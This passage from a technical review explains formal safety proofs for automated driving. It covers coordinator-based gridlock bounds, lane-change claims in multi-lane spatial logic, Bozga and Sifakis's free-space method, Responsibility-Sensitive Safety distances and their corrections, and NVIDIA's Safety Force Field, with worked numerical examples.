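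The traffic rules alone do not satisfy the coordinator's condition, as the roundabout shows, so the coordinator also has to limit how many vehicles enter any loop of road. By the paper's count, a loop could become blocked once it holds one vehicle for every junction plus one for each full f_min of road on every stretch between junctions. In a roundabout with four entrances and 20 metres of road between neighbouring entrances, an f_min of 5 metres gives 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 vehicles, so the coordinator has to hold back new arrivals before the roundabout contains 20.

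The proof traces which vehicle is blocking which. If every vehicle is stationary, each is waiting for another that is in front of it or in the junction it needs to enter. Because the number of vehicles is finite, following these links eventually leads back to a vehicle already visited. The blocked vehicles therefore form a ring, which lies on one of the loops. If that loop is not full, it contains an empty junction or a gap of at least f_min, and the coordinator can give that space to a vehicle.

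Theorem 2 still guarantees little to any particular passenger, because it would hold even if one car drove round an empty block while a hundred others waited forever. Fairness would need a further condition, such as a limit on how often other vehicles may go ahead of a waiting one.

### Claiming a lane before reserving it

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) describes how cars on a motorway can reserve space among themselves, without a central coordinator. Each car has a reservation, which is the stretch of lane it occupies plus its braking distance. A car that wants to change lanes first makes a claim, which is an equally long stretch of the neighbouring lane. Like a turn signal, a claim shows where the car wants to go but gives it no right to drive there.

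The researchers wrote the safety property in a multi-lane spatial logic, which describes how reservations, claims and empty stretches lie next to one another on the road:

for any two different cars c and d, ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩.

re(c) stands for space that car c has reserved, and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". In words, no two cars have reserved the same piece of lane. The logic contains no speeds or distances, so the proof about overlaps doesn't require solving equations of motion.

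A lane change takes four steps:

1. The car claims space on the neighbouring lane.
2. It checks whether its claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation. If so, it withdraws the claim and stays in its lane.
3. If there is no overlap, it turns the claim into a reservation within a set time. It now holds space on both lanes and moves across.
4. When it has finished, it gives up the space on the old lane.

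Claims matter when cars in the left and right lanes both want the same gap in the middle lane. If each checked only for reservations, both would find the gap empty and could move into it at once. Hilscher and colleagues note that an earlier safety argument, from a Californian project on automated motorways, omitted this case. With claims, the cars detect the conflict before either has reserved the gap.

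The safety proof is again an induction, but over events instead of fixed cycles. It assumes that no reservations overlap at the start. Making or withdrawing a claim does not change any reservation, and giving up a lane only makes a reservation smaller. In a lane change, only turning a claim into a reservation could create an overlap. The new reservation consists of the car's old one and the claimed space. The old one overlapped with no other car's reservation by the induction hypothesis, and the car has just checked the claimed space, so the new reservation doesn't overlap with any other either. The proof involves only two cars at a time, so it holds for any number of cars.

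Reservations also change as cars drive and accelerate, and the proof assumes that each car has a distance controller that keeps the reservations apart. Bozga and Sifakis prove this part with their two contracts, but their free spaces are lengths along a single route, and they only sketch an extension to two-dimensional regions for overtaking. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, later connected the lane model to equations for the cars' motion. Hilscher, Linker and Olderog (2013), in *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads*, adapted the lane model to two-way traffic, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses a version in which cars claim and reserve parts of a junction. The original model is still used for motorways, for example in *Enforcing Timing Properties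 in Motorway Traffic* (2023).

### What a car cannot see

The four-step method assumes that every car can perceive every other car's braking distance. Real sensors detect a car's body, but its braking distance depends on its speed, brakes, tyres and load.

In *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*, Linker used a theorem prover to confirm that safety depends on whether a car can perceive other cars' braking distances. In his example, a car moves into a lane ahead of a faster one. The car changing lanes sees only the faster car's body, well clear of its own reservation, so the move looks safe. The faster car knows its own braking distance, which reaches into the space the first car has just taken. Linker's original safety theorem still holds from the first car's point of view, but it no longer implies that the faster car can stop.

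Hilscher and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in which the car behind helps. The car that wants to change lanes broadcasts a request, and a car behind it on the target lane compares the claimed space with its own reservation. If the two do not overlap and the car behind is not changing lanes itself, it agrees and refuses other cars' requests for the same gap. If no car answers within a set time, the first car may change lanes only if it can see no possible helper behind it. It must see far enough to detect the fastest car with the weakest brakes, which means at least 250 metres for a car doing 50 m/s (180 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s².

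Linker repaired his theorem in a similar way. Under the new rule, a car may reserve a lane only if neither its own view nor the other car's contains an overlap. It cannot calculate the other car's view, so the two have to exchange information even without a central coordinator.

### Two cars that keep giving way

The lane-change method can also stall. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, checked a small model of it with a program that searches all possible sequences of events. Her main example had three cars on four lanes, all driving at the same constant speed. The search found no collisions, but it found endless loops in which no car ever changed lanes.

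In one loop, two cars on either side of a lane kept claiming it and withdrawing without any time passing, so the third car never got a turn, although nothing was in its way. Schwammberger fixed this by making each car wait before acting on its claim. The two cars could still block each other forever by repeatedly claiming the same lane. She added a second wait of variable length after a failed attempt, then used the search to confirm that the cars no longer blocked each other permanently. One of them might still get the lane far more often than the other.

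The time this kind of search takes grows quickly with the number of cars. The final check took less than 3 seconds with three cars and 1,025 seconds with four, and with five it did not finish within a day. The induction proof of safety is a page long and covers any number of cars, but there is no equally general proof that they all eventually change lanes.

### Free spaces without a coordinator

No authority allocates road to ordinary traffic, and many vehicles cannot communicate with each other. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) therefore removed the coordinator. Each vehicle works out its own free space from what it can see and from its right of way. The method assumes that the perception software correctly maps the surroundings, including the positions and speeds of visible vehicles.

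They call the planner's input a driving configuration. It consists of the ego vehicle's state, the vehicles and signals ahead on its route, and the nearest vehicle approaching on each road that joins or crosses the route. There are three types:

- **Road:** there is no junction in view, so the vehicle only has to respect the vehicle ahead and the speed limits.
- **Merging:** the route joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority.
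- **Crossing:** the route passes through a junction with traffic lights, a yield sign or stop signs.

The vehicle must also allow for what it cannot see. It assumes there is a fictitious vehicle at the furthest visible point of its route, and it must be able to stop for that vehicle. If it sees nobody on a priority road, it assumes a vehicle is just out of sight there and approaching at the speed limit.

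Merging and crossing have two phases. In the caution phase, the vehicle approaches the sign or light so that it can always stop in front of it. It enters the progress phase only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign, this condition is

V·t + B(V) ≤ d,

where V is the speed limit on the priority road, t is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the conflict area, and d is the distance from the approaching vehicle to the conflict point. The approaching vehicle covers at most V·t in that time. The extra B(V) ensures that its free space ends before the conflict point, so the two spaces cannot overlap.

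Suppose the ego vehicle is standing at the sign and has to travel 20 metres to clear the area. Accelerating at 2.5 m/s², it takes 4 seconds. On a priority road with a limit of 50 km/h, another vehicle covers 56 metres in that time and needs 28 more to stop if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². The ego vehicle may therefore go only if the nearest approaching vehicle, real or fictitious, is at least 84 metres away.

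To have clearance at a traffic light, the vehicle must be able to reach the light before a yellow phase would end and leave the junction before crossing traffic gets a green light. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that stopped first goes first.

### From safe configurations to a safe journey

The main theorem of the 2024 paper is that if all the vehicles start in safe configurations and follow these policies, they never collide and always comply with the modelled traffic rules. A configuration is safe if the vehicle can stop within its free space and, when that space reaches into a conflict area, the clearance condition holds. The induction over one cycle has four steps:

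1. If every configuration is safe, no free spaces overlap. Vehicles on the same road keep behind one another, and the clearance conditions separate vehicles whose routes meet.
2. Every vehicle stays inside its free space during the cycle, so there is no collision.
3. No new obstacle appears so close ahead that a vehicle cannot stop for it. A vehicle that gives way enters a priority road only after leaving enough room.
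4. Every configuration is therefore safe at the start of the next cycle, even if its type has changed.

Engineers can thus prove each policy safe for its own type of configuration, and the theorem covers any journey made up of them. They don't have to examine every combination of manoeuvres. However, the theorem has four conditions:

- Ordinary stretches of road separate all junctions and merging points, so a vehicle never has to deal with two at once.
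- A vehicle's view never gets shorter. The furthest visible point on its route does not move back towards it, and it does not lose sight of part of a side road that it could see before.
- Speed limits are well separated and do not increase on the approach to a junction or merging point.
- The cycle is short enough that vΔt ≤ B(v) at every speed from the lowest speed limit upwards.

Bozga and Sifakis call these assumptions mild, but some of them fail on ordinary roads. City junctions are often close together, and fog can suddenly shorten a car's view. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 59 metres to stop, so if fog cuts its view to 40 metres, the fictitious vehicle is suddenly too close. This breaks another form of the earlier rule that free space may never shrink. An engineer could write that rule into a coordinator's software, but no one can prevent the weather from reducing visibility.

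The condition on the cycle also qualifies the earlier claim that a long cycle is always safe. In the 2024 method, a vehicle's free space is never longer than the braking distance from the speed limit. At a limit of 5 km/h, that distance is 28 centimetres. A vehicle driving at the limit covers 1.4 metres in a second, so with a one-second cycle it could leave its free space before the next check. The paper gives 200 milliseconds as the longest permissible cycle for these values.

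The treatment of lane changes is incomplete. The paper lists three requirements: the vehicle behind in the new lane can stop in time, the ego vehicle can stop behind the vehicle ahead in that lane, and neither neighbour in the old lane is changing lanes. The policy as written checks only the first two. The proof's list of safety conditions omits lane changes, and the proof does not work through that case. None of the three requirements accounts for a car entering the same gap from a third lane, the conflict that Hilscher and colleagues resolve with claims. The theorem is more convincing for junctions with signs and lights than for overtaking on a motorway.

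The 2024 theorem also has no counterpart to Theorem 2, because preventing gridlock required a coordinator that could count the vehicles in a roundabout, and a single vehicle sees only its own surroundings. A vehicle can get stuck even when there is no other traffic. If a parked lorry limits its view of the priority road to 60 metres, the fictitious vehicle is always closer than the required 84 metres, and the ego vehicle waits at the yield sign until the lorry moves.

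## Safe distances between pairs of vehicles: the RSS proof

Bozga and Sifakis proved their theorems for roads where every vehicle follows the same policy, whereas RSS is meant for a car among human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin the RSS proof with two cars in one lane and calculate how far apart they must be. They then extend the argument to the rest of the traffic, one pair of road users at a time.

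They start from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front of you.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even if it is yours.
4. Take care where your view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

A computer can't check whether a cut-in is reckless, so each rule has to be stated mathematically. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a pair, made up of a condition on the current positions and speeds and a proper response. The pair is safe if a car that starts the response while the condition holds will not collide. The monitor only has to check whether the condition, an inequality, holds now, because the proof covers what happens after the response starts.

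### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another and neither ever reverses. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the contract allows for. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking it can guarantee, until it stops. If the cars' speeds are v_r and v_f, the rear car needs a gap of

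d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f,

or zero if the result is negative. The last column below is for two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_rρ | Rear car's travel at its present speed before it brakes | 10.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel because it may be accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r | Its braking distance from the new speed, 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
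| −v_f²/2b_f | Braking distance of the car ahead | −25.0 m |
| d_min | Gap needed | 40.4 m |

Most of this gap comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also guarantee braking of 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough. The formula treats b_r as fixed, but *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich et al., 2026) adjusts it for a car that is about to lose its brakes.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. It assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, so the front car loses speed faster than the rear car until the front car stops. If the rear car starts out slower, the gap grows until the rear car becomes the faster one, then shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and d_min covers both.

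### Dangerous situations and the induction

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car's proper response is then as follows:

- During the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a.
- After that, it must brake at b_r or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous.
- If it is stationary and the situation is dangerous, it must not start driving.

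The front car has only one duty, which is not to brake harder than b_f.

A situation can be "dangerous" while the rear car can still avoid a crash. In the worked example, suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² just as the gap reaches 40.4 metres. Half a second later, the rear car is travelling at 21 m/s, the front car at 16 m/s, and the gap is 39.1 metres. The situation is dangerous because the safe distance for these new speeds is 55.3 metres. But the rear car has used up its response time and now brakes, which requires a gap of 21²/8 − 16²/16 = 39.1 metres. This equals the current gap, so the rear car stops with its bumper touching the front car.

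Keeping the gap above d_min is therefore not an invariant, so the proof has to allow for periods of danger. It constructs a sequence of times t₀, t₁, t₂, … and shows that there is no collision between consecutive times and no danger at any time in the sequence after t₀.

1. **Base case.** Let t₀ = 0, and let t₁ be the moment when the rear car first starts to drive. It may not start in a dangerous situation, so there is no danger at t₁. Before t₁ it was stationary, so it cannot have hit anyone ahead.
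2. **Until danger begins.** Assume that there is no danger at t_i, and let t_b be the next moment at which the situation becomes dangerous. There is no collision before t_b, because the gap becomes unsafe before the cars touch. If t_b never comes, there is never a collision.
3. **During the danger.** Let t_e be the first moment after t_b when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. There is no collision between t_b and t_e, because the gap at t_b was just large enough for the whole proper response, even if the front car brakes at b_f throughout.
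4. **The next time in the sequence.** If the gap is safe at t_e, let t_{i+1} = t_e. If the rear car has stopped, let t_{i+1} be the moment when it next starts to drive. It may start only when there is no danger. If it never starts again, it cannot hit anyone.

The definition of the safe distance matters in step 3, the only step that depends on how far cars travel while they react and brake. To extend the proof to other kinds of road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues look for new definitions of distance and response under which step 3 still holds.

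The intervals in this induction can have any length. On a quiet road, the interval from t_i to t_b might last an hour. A real monitor still runs in cycles, so engineers have to include the cycle time in ρ.

### Combining the limits from many neighbours

Every proper response to a car ahead is an upper limit on acceleration, so a car can satisfy all of these limits by obeying the lowest. Doubling the number of neighbours doubles the number of calculations but doesn't change the induction, which concerns only one pair of cars.

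The front car in a pair must brake no harder than b_f = 8 m/s². A car with others ahead and behind may have to brake at b_r = 4 m/s² or more for the car ahead, while staying within the 8 m/s² limit for the car behind. It can always do both because b_r is smaller than b_f.

This property would no longer hold if a car had to speed up for a fast car behind it. If that rule required an acceleration of at least 1 m/s² while a braking car ahead required −4 m/s² or less, no acceleration would satisfy both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and needs a different proof.

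Swerving also complicates the pairwise argument. If the car ahead can swerve around an obstacle, the car behind then has to deal with that obstacle. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) therefore accounts for a third vehicle when it derives the gap between the first two, then proves by induction over blocks of vehicles that the whole line is safe. The resulting gaps can be shorter than those of RSS at high speeds, and the cars can go back to the RSS distance at low speeds. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) likewise starts with worst-case braking for one pair and derives conditions under which the result extends to a whole platoon.

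### When the rear car has the better brakes

The formula can fail if the rear car's guaranteed braking is stronger than the strongest braking assumed of the car ahead. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², and there is no response time. The braking distances are 45 and 40 metres, so the formula gives a safe gap of 5 metres. But after t seconds of braking, the gap is

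5 − 10t + 2.5t²,

which reaches zero after about 0.6 seconds. The rear car hits the front car while still going 25 km/h faster. On paper, it then drives through the front car, and both come to rest at the same point. The formula checks only the stopping points, so it misses the crash.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, reported this problem and proposed a longer distance for such cases. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, found that the proposal lacked a condition. They look at the speeds u_r and u_f at the end of the response time. The original formula falls short only if the rear car is then faster but would still stop first, or at the same time:

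u_f ≤ u_r ≤ (b_r/b_f)u_f.

In that case, the cars are closest when their speeds are equal, which happens while both are still moving. The gap needed at the end of the response time is

(u_r − u_f)²/2(b_r − b_f),

and the rear car also has to allow for any change in the gap during the response time. In the example, this gives 10²/10 = 10 metres, twice the original distance.

If the front car would stop first, the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, and the original formula is correct. In one of Sidorenko and colleagues' examples, the original formula gives too short a distance for response times between 0.45 and 1.3 seconds. For a response time of 2 seconds it is correct again and gives 32.2 metres, while Koopman and colleagues' version gives 38.2 metres. Their version is safe, but it sometimes requires a longer distance than necessary.

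The error can arise even when both cars start at the same speed. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car begins braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the correct distance is 1 metre.

RSS can still be safe for cars with good brakes. The proof holds if engineers choose values with b_r below b_f, and a rear car that brakes harder than b_r only ends up further back. The danger comes from using more accurate values to drive closer, for example behind a lorry known to have weak brakes. The RSS paper suggests a higher b_r for automated cars because they brake more effectively than typical human drivers. In the first example, assuming that the front car can also brake at 10 m/s² would give a safe gap of 25 metres, so the corrected formula shortens the gap by 15 metres without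 causing a crash.

Sidorenko and colleagues also account for what the rear car actually does during its response time. RSS assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can. If the car's controller guarantees that it won't speed up, the safe distance in the worked example falls from 40.4 metres to 35. When a controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, engineers can use any upper limit on its acceleration. The resulting distance is never too short, and a tighter limit reduces it.

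### Sideways distance

On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways distance is unsafe too. The safe sideways distance assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. After that, they must still be a small distance μ apart. RSS also uses μ to ignore small wobbles, since no driver can keep a car's sideways speed at exactly zero.

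Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s² and μ is 20 centimetres. Two cars driving straight then need 26 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 73 centimetres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat the induction for any pair of cars on such a road and conclude that if all cars respond properly at all times, none will collide. This theorem assumes more than the single-lane one, which requires only that the rear car respond properly and the front car not brake too hard or reverse. To define lane positions on bends, they mathematically straighten each lane and measure sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane counts as driving straight.

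The fifth rule adds a duty to avoid other people's accidents. An evasive manoeuvre must never break the limits of the basic proper response, so the theorem still holds. But RSS doesn't prove that an evasive manoeuvre exists, or that it will work if the other driver does something unexpected.

### Right of way

Where two routes cross or merge, neither car is simply "behind" the other. RSS treats their lengthwise distance as safe in any of three cases:

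- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- The car closer to the crossing could brake as hard as the contract allows, and the other could still stop behind it.
- For every point the two routes share, the times at which one car could arrive don't overlap with those of the other.

With the values from the worked example, a car approaching on a side road at 10 m/s satisfies the first condition until it is 20.4 metres from the main road. If it is any closer, it might not be able to stop in time, and one of the other conditions has to hold.

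A green light gives a route priority. Even so, a car approaching on green must brake if it has enough room to stop and another car is stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red. Each car brakes along its own route, so the limits from different neighbours still don't conflict. The paper says the induction is easy to extend to these definitions but doesn't give the extended proof.

RSS takes the priorities as given from traffic law, and its three conditions are also choices about what careful driving means. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tests these choices against 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4 per cent of light-vehicle crashes. Mobileye concedes that RSS may blame only the car with priority when many people would also blame the one that pulled out. It defends this as caution, because RSS would never clear its own car where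 people would blame it. That is reasonable for designing a car, but it makes RSS less suitable as a neutral way of judging everyone else.

### Pedestrians and blocked views

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same ideas with different numbers and routes. A person standing in a residential street could walk off in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person would move 25 centimetres during the response time and another 25 while stopping. A car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres around them.

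With the same values, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, but its formula gives only about 5 metres. Forgetting to divide the squared speed by twice the braking rate would give roughly the larger figure. The mistake is a safe one here because it makes the distance longer than necessary, but it shows how easily an error can get into hand-written calculations.

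Priority again depends on the place. In a residential street, the pedestrian usually has it. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement. The car must brake if they step out while it can still stop, but if they step out too late for that and the car hits them, RSS does not hold it responsible. This rule is a decision about how to share the risk, and no proof could settle whether it is right.

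A blocked view is another problem for the theorem, because RSS lets a car ignore hidden road users whose behaviour would be unreasonable. The paper argues that if everyone allows for others who might be hidden, they all behave as if they could see each other, and no collisions occur.

The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. Two road users 10 centimetres apart can see each other. If two who are further apart cannot see each other, there must be a third between them who responds properly to both. The hidden pair therefore cannot dismiss their situation as one that proper driving would never produce, so they must also respond to each other.

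As written, this argument covers only road users hidden by other road users, not those hidden by a building at a junction, which is the paper's first example of a blocked view. Assuming limits on the speeds of hidden vehicles could probably extend the argument to buildings, since a car that allows for every hidden vehicle within the limits also allows for the one actually there. But this needs a separate argument, and the collision-free result depends on everyone staying within those limits.

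### Reaching the hard shoulder

The proper response to a car ahead can leave the ego vehicle stopped in a motorway lane. This avoids a collision, but stopping on the hard shoulder would be better. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS to prove that a response also achieves a goal, such as reaching the hard shoulder.

The Hoare quadruple {P} α {Q} : S adds a fourth part, S, to the Hoare triples used for free spaces. The manoeuvre α must also finish, and S must hold throughout it. For pulling over, Q is "the car has stopped at the chosen place on the shoulder" and S is "the car keeps its RSS distances". Because α has to finish, the proof also guarantees progress, which ordinary RSS does not.

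Changing two lanes and then stopping is hard to analyse all at once, so the method splits the manoeuvre into stages. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that engineers start with the final goal and work backwards. The condition that each stage needs at its start becomes the goal of the stage before it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, takes 3 seconds to change lanes and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least 50 metres before its stopping place. Each lane change takes 60 metres, so the car must begin the second at least 110 metres before that place and the first at least 170 metres before it. Each stage also needs safe gaps to the cars in the lanes involved, so the full condition includes their positions and speeds. If this condition holds at the start,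 the car can complete the manoeuvre.

The guarantee of reaching the shoulder rests on the strong assumption that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines two baseline controllers in a layered version of Simplex. The first carries out the goal-aware response. If another vehicle changes speed, the second takes over with the original RSS response, which avoids a collision but may not reach the shoulder. Eberhart and colleagues proved that the layered system is safe whether or not the speeds stay constant, and that it also reaches the shoulder if they do.

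Other drivers change speed all the time, so the stronger guarantee will often lapse when the car needs it. The car may still reach the shoulder, but there is no longer a proof that it will. The method is more convincing as a way to build complicated manoeuvres from simple ones. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for junctions.

### RSS distances and the way people drive

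Xu, Wang and Wu calibrated the RSS parameters using a naturalistic driving study, in which instruments record people's everyday trips. Hasuo cites a set of their values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

For two cars at 20 m/s, these values give a gap of 34 metres, or 1.7 seconds. At 30 m/s they give 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds. Motorway drivers often keep less than the 45 metres in the earlier RSS example, so a car using these values would leave more room than many of them do, and other cars would probably keep moving into the gap.

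Faster reactions would help only a little, since even a car that responded instantly would need 56 metres. Stronger guaranteed braking would help much more. At 6 m/s² instead of 4, with the same 0.3-second response time, the gap falls to 31 metres, about one second of driving. But the car would have to be able to brake that hard whenever it relied on the formula, including on wet roads.

Sidorenko and colleagues cite further parameter studies, including one on German motorways. They also cite simulations by Chai and colleagues in which poorly chosen values made the gaps unnecessarily long and the road less efficient. Recordings can show what gaps people keep and how hard they usually brake, but they contain few emergency stops, and the proof depends on how hard the car ahead can brake at most. Raising that limit from 8 m/s² to 10 m/s², the value in the German rule, increases the calibrated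 gap at 30 m/s from 70 to 81 metres.

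## Claimed sets in space and time: the Safety Force Field

RSS checks lengthwise and sideways distances separately. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field (SFF) computes all the space each road user needs at each moment while coming to a stop, and checks whether any two of these space-time volumes overlap. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts with a car moving along a line and adds steering later.

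### What a braking car claims

A vehicle's safety procedure is to brake at least as hard as a fixed schedule requires until it stops. A second schedule sets the hardest braking that others need to expect. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, and the two schedules are constant decelerations of 5 and 8 m/s². One second after it starts braking, the car will have travelled between 11 and 12.5 metres, and it will stop after between 14.1 and 22.5 metres.

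The two schedules are curves on a graph of position against time, and the claimed set is the region between them, extended by the length of the car. It contains every place the car could occupy at each moment if it began its safety procedure now. A wall's claimed set covers the same place at all times.

If two such cars drive towards each other, each needs up to 22.5 metres to stop, so their claimed sets meet when the gap is 45 metres. Before that, neither has to do anything. At 45 metres both must brake, and they stop with their bumpers touching. If only one of them brakes, they collide after 1.8 seconds at a closing speed of 76 km/h.

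When one car follows another, only the rear car has to brake. The sets meet when the front edge of the rear car's set, given by its safety procedure, reaches the back edge of the front car's set, given by the hardest braking. For two cars at 20 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the sets meet at a gap of 25 metres. RSS required 40.4 metres with the same braking values. The whole difference comes from the response time, which RSS includes and SFF leaves out of the basic sets.

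SFF compares the cars' positions at every moment, not just where they stop, so it avoids the error in the original RSS formula for a rear car with better brakes. In the example where that formula gave 5 metres, the claimed sets already meet at the correct distance of 10 metres.

In all these cases, every road user must apply its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before and whenever claimed sets intersect. No road user may brake harder than the second schedule allows.

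### Why the sets never overlap

The proof depends on the property that a claimed set does not grow while its owner applies the safety procedure. Suppose the car at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for one second. It covers 12 metres and slows to 9 m/s. It can then stop between 17.1 and 20.1 metres from its starting point, which is inside the original range of 14.1 to 22.5 metres. The range narrows because the original set included every way of braking within the two schedules, and the first second of braking rules some of them out.

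If the car had held its speed instead, its set would have reached 37.5 metres. If it had braked at 10 m/s², it could have stopped after only 11.6 metres, on road that the car behind may have assumed would be clear.

Nistér and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose the claimed sets of two road users overlap for the first time at some moment T.
2. By the rule, both had started their safety procedures before T, when their sets were still separate.
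3. Neither set has grown since, so each set at T lies inside the earlier one. The earlier sets did not overlap, so the sets at T cannot overlap either.

This contradicts the first step, so the sets never overlap. Every road user's current position belongs to its own claimed set, so there is no collision.

Engineers have to choose the schedules carefully to keep this property. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the software adds that delay to every claimed set. At 15 m/s, the set reaches 27 metres ahead. After one second, the car has travelled 13.8 metres and slowed to 11.5 m/s. If the software adds another 0.3-second delay even though the brakes are already on, the recalculated set reaches 30.5 metres from the original position. The third step then fails because the set has grown during the safety procedure. To prevent this, the calculation has to account for the braking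 already under way.

### Doing at least as well as braking

The argument by contradiction covers road users that carry out the safety procedure itself. Braking would not help when another car is close behind, so the rule lets the front car hold its speed or accelerate. SFF decides which actions are "at least as good" using a safety potential ρ, a number that is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap.

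One version of ρ measures time. Suppose the two oncoming cars are only 40 metres apart when they start braking at 5 m/s². They collide after 2 seconds, when each still needs one more second to stop, so ρ is 1 + 1 = 2 seconds. A larger ρ generally means a collision at higher speed.

If x_A and x_B are the states of the two cars (position, direction and speed), the chain rule of calculus splits the change in ρ into a part for each car:

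dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x_A)·(dx_A/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x_B)·(dx_B/dt).

A car that applies its safety procedure makes its own term zero or negative, because its claimed set does not grow. SFF also allows any other action that makes the term no larger than the procedure would. If both cars comply, ρ cannot rise, so it stays at zero if it started there. With several neighbours, the car must meet this condition for each one, which the safety procedure always does.

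The rule still applies after someone has broken it. The two cars that start braking 40 metres apart still collide, but at a closing speed of 36 km/h instead of 108 km/h.

### The invariant, cycle by cycle

Expressed as an inductive invariant, the SFF theorem is that no two claimed sets overlap at the start of any cycle. This holds when all road users are stationary in separate places. If a road user applies its safety procedure for a cycle, its new claimed set lies inside its old one. Any other action may enlarge the set, so the monitor must check that the enlarged set doesn't overlap any other road user's.

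The rule requires action before an overlap, but a monitor acts only once per cycle. Suppose the two oncoming cars are 47 metres apart and their monitors run every 0.1 seconds. If one car brakes now, the other can safely hold its speed for one more cycle, because together they need 46.5 metres to stop. But if both hold their speed, they end the cycle 44 metres apart and need 45 metres to stop. Each monitor must therefore also allow for the other car's set growing during the cycle, which here means braking when the gap is below 48 metres.

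Response delays add more distance. If both cars take half a second to react, they must decide to brake at 60 metres, so that their brakes take effect at 45. Nistér and colleagues leave this margin to each manufacturer. They argue that a standard should govern when a car visibly starts to brake, so a car with slower electronics has to decide earlier. NVIDIA's patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), describes one way to do this, which is to run the check for the current time plus an estimated delay.

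The invariant also holds only if all road users comply and brake at least as hard as others expect. If one of the oncoming cars can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 5 m/s² will act 5.6 metres too late. Unlike Bozga and Sifakis's coordinator, the ego vehicle has to estimate other road users' claims from sensor data, and those road users haven't agreed to follow the rule.

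### Steering, pedestrians and hidden road users

When vehicles can steer, a claimed set has two dimensions of space and one of time. The proof stays the same, but engineers have to decide how a vehicle steers while it brakes. In a car park or at low speed, it can continue straight ahead or hold the steering wheel still. Neither requires the car to detect lanes, which is useful because cars usually have more ways of detecting obstacles than of detecting lanes.

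On a fast bend, a procedure that brakes in a straight line would claim space outside the car's lane. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a straight path of that length ends about 5.6 metres to the side of the curve, which is more than a lane's width. The procedure for fast roads therefore follows the lane. During a lane change, it brakes while quickly aligning the car with the road.

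A driver who cuts in too closely must steer back but need not brake, because accelerating increases the gap. The driver behind should brake and may also steer away. If there is a car on each side, braking hard and following the lane may be the only option.

Pedestrians may change direction suddenly, so their "safety procedure" can be to run in any direction as fast as they can. Their claimed set is then a circle that widens with time, and the car has to do all the avoiding. The proof still holds, because every second that passes rules out some of the places a person could have reached.

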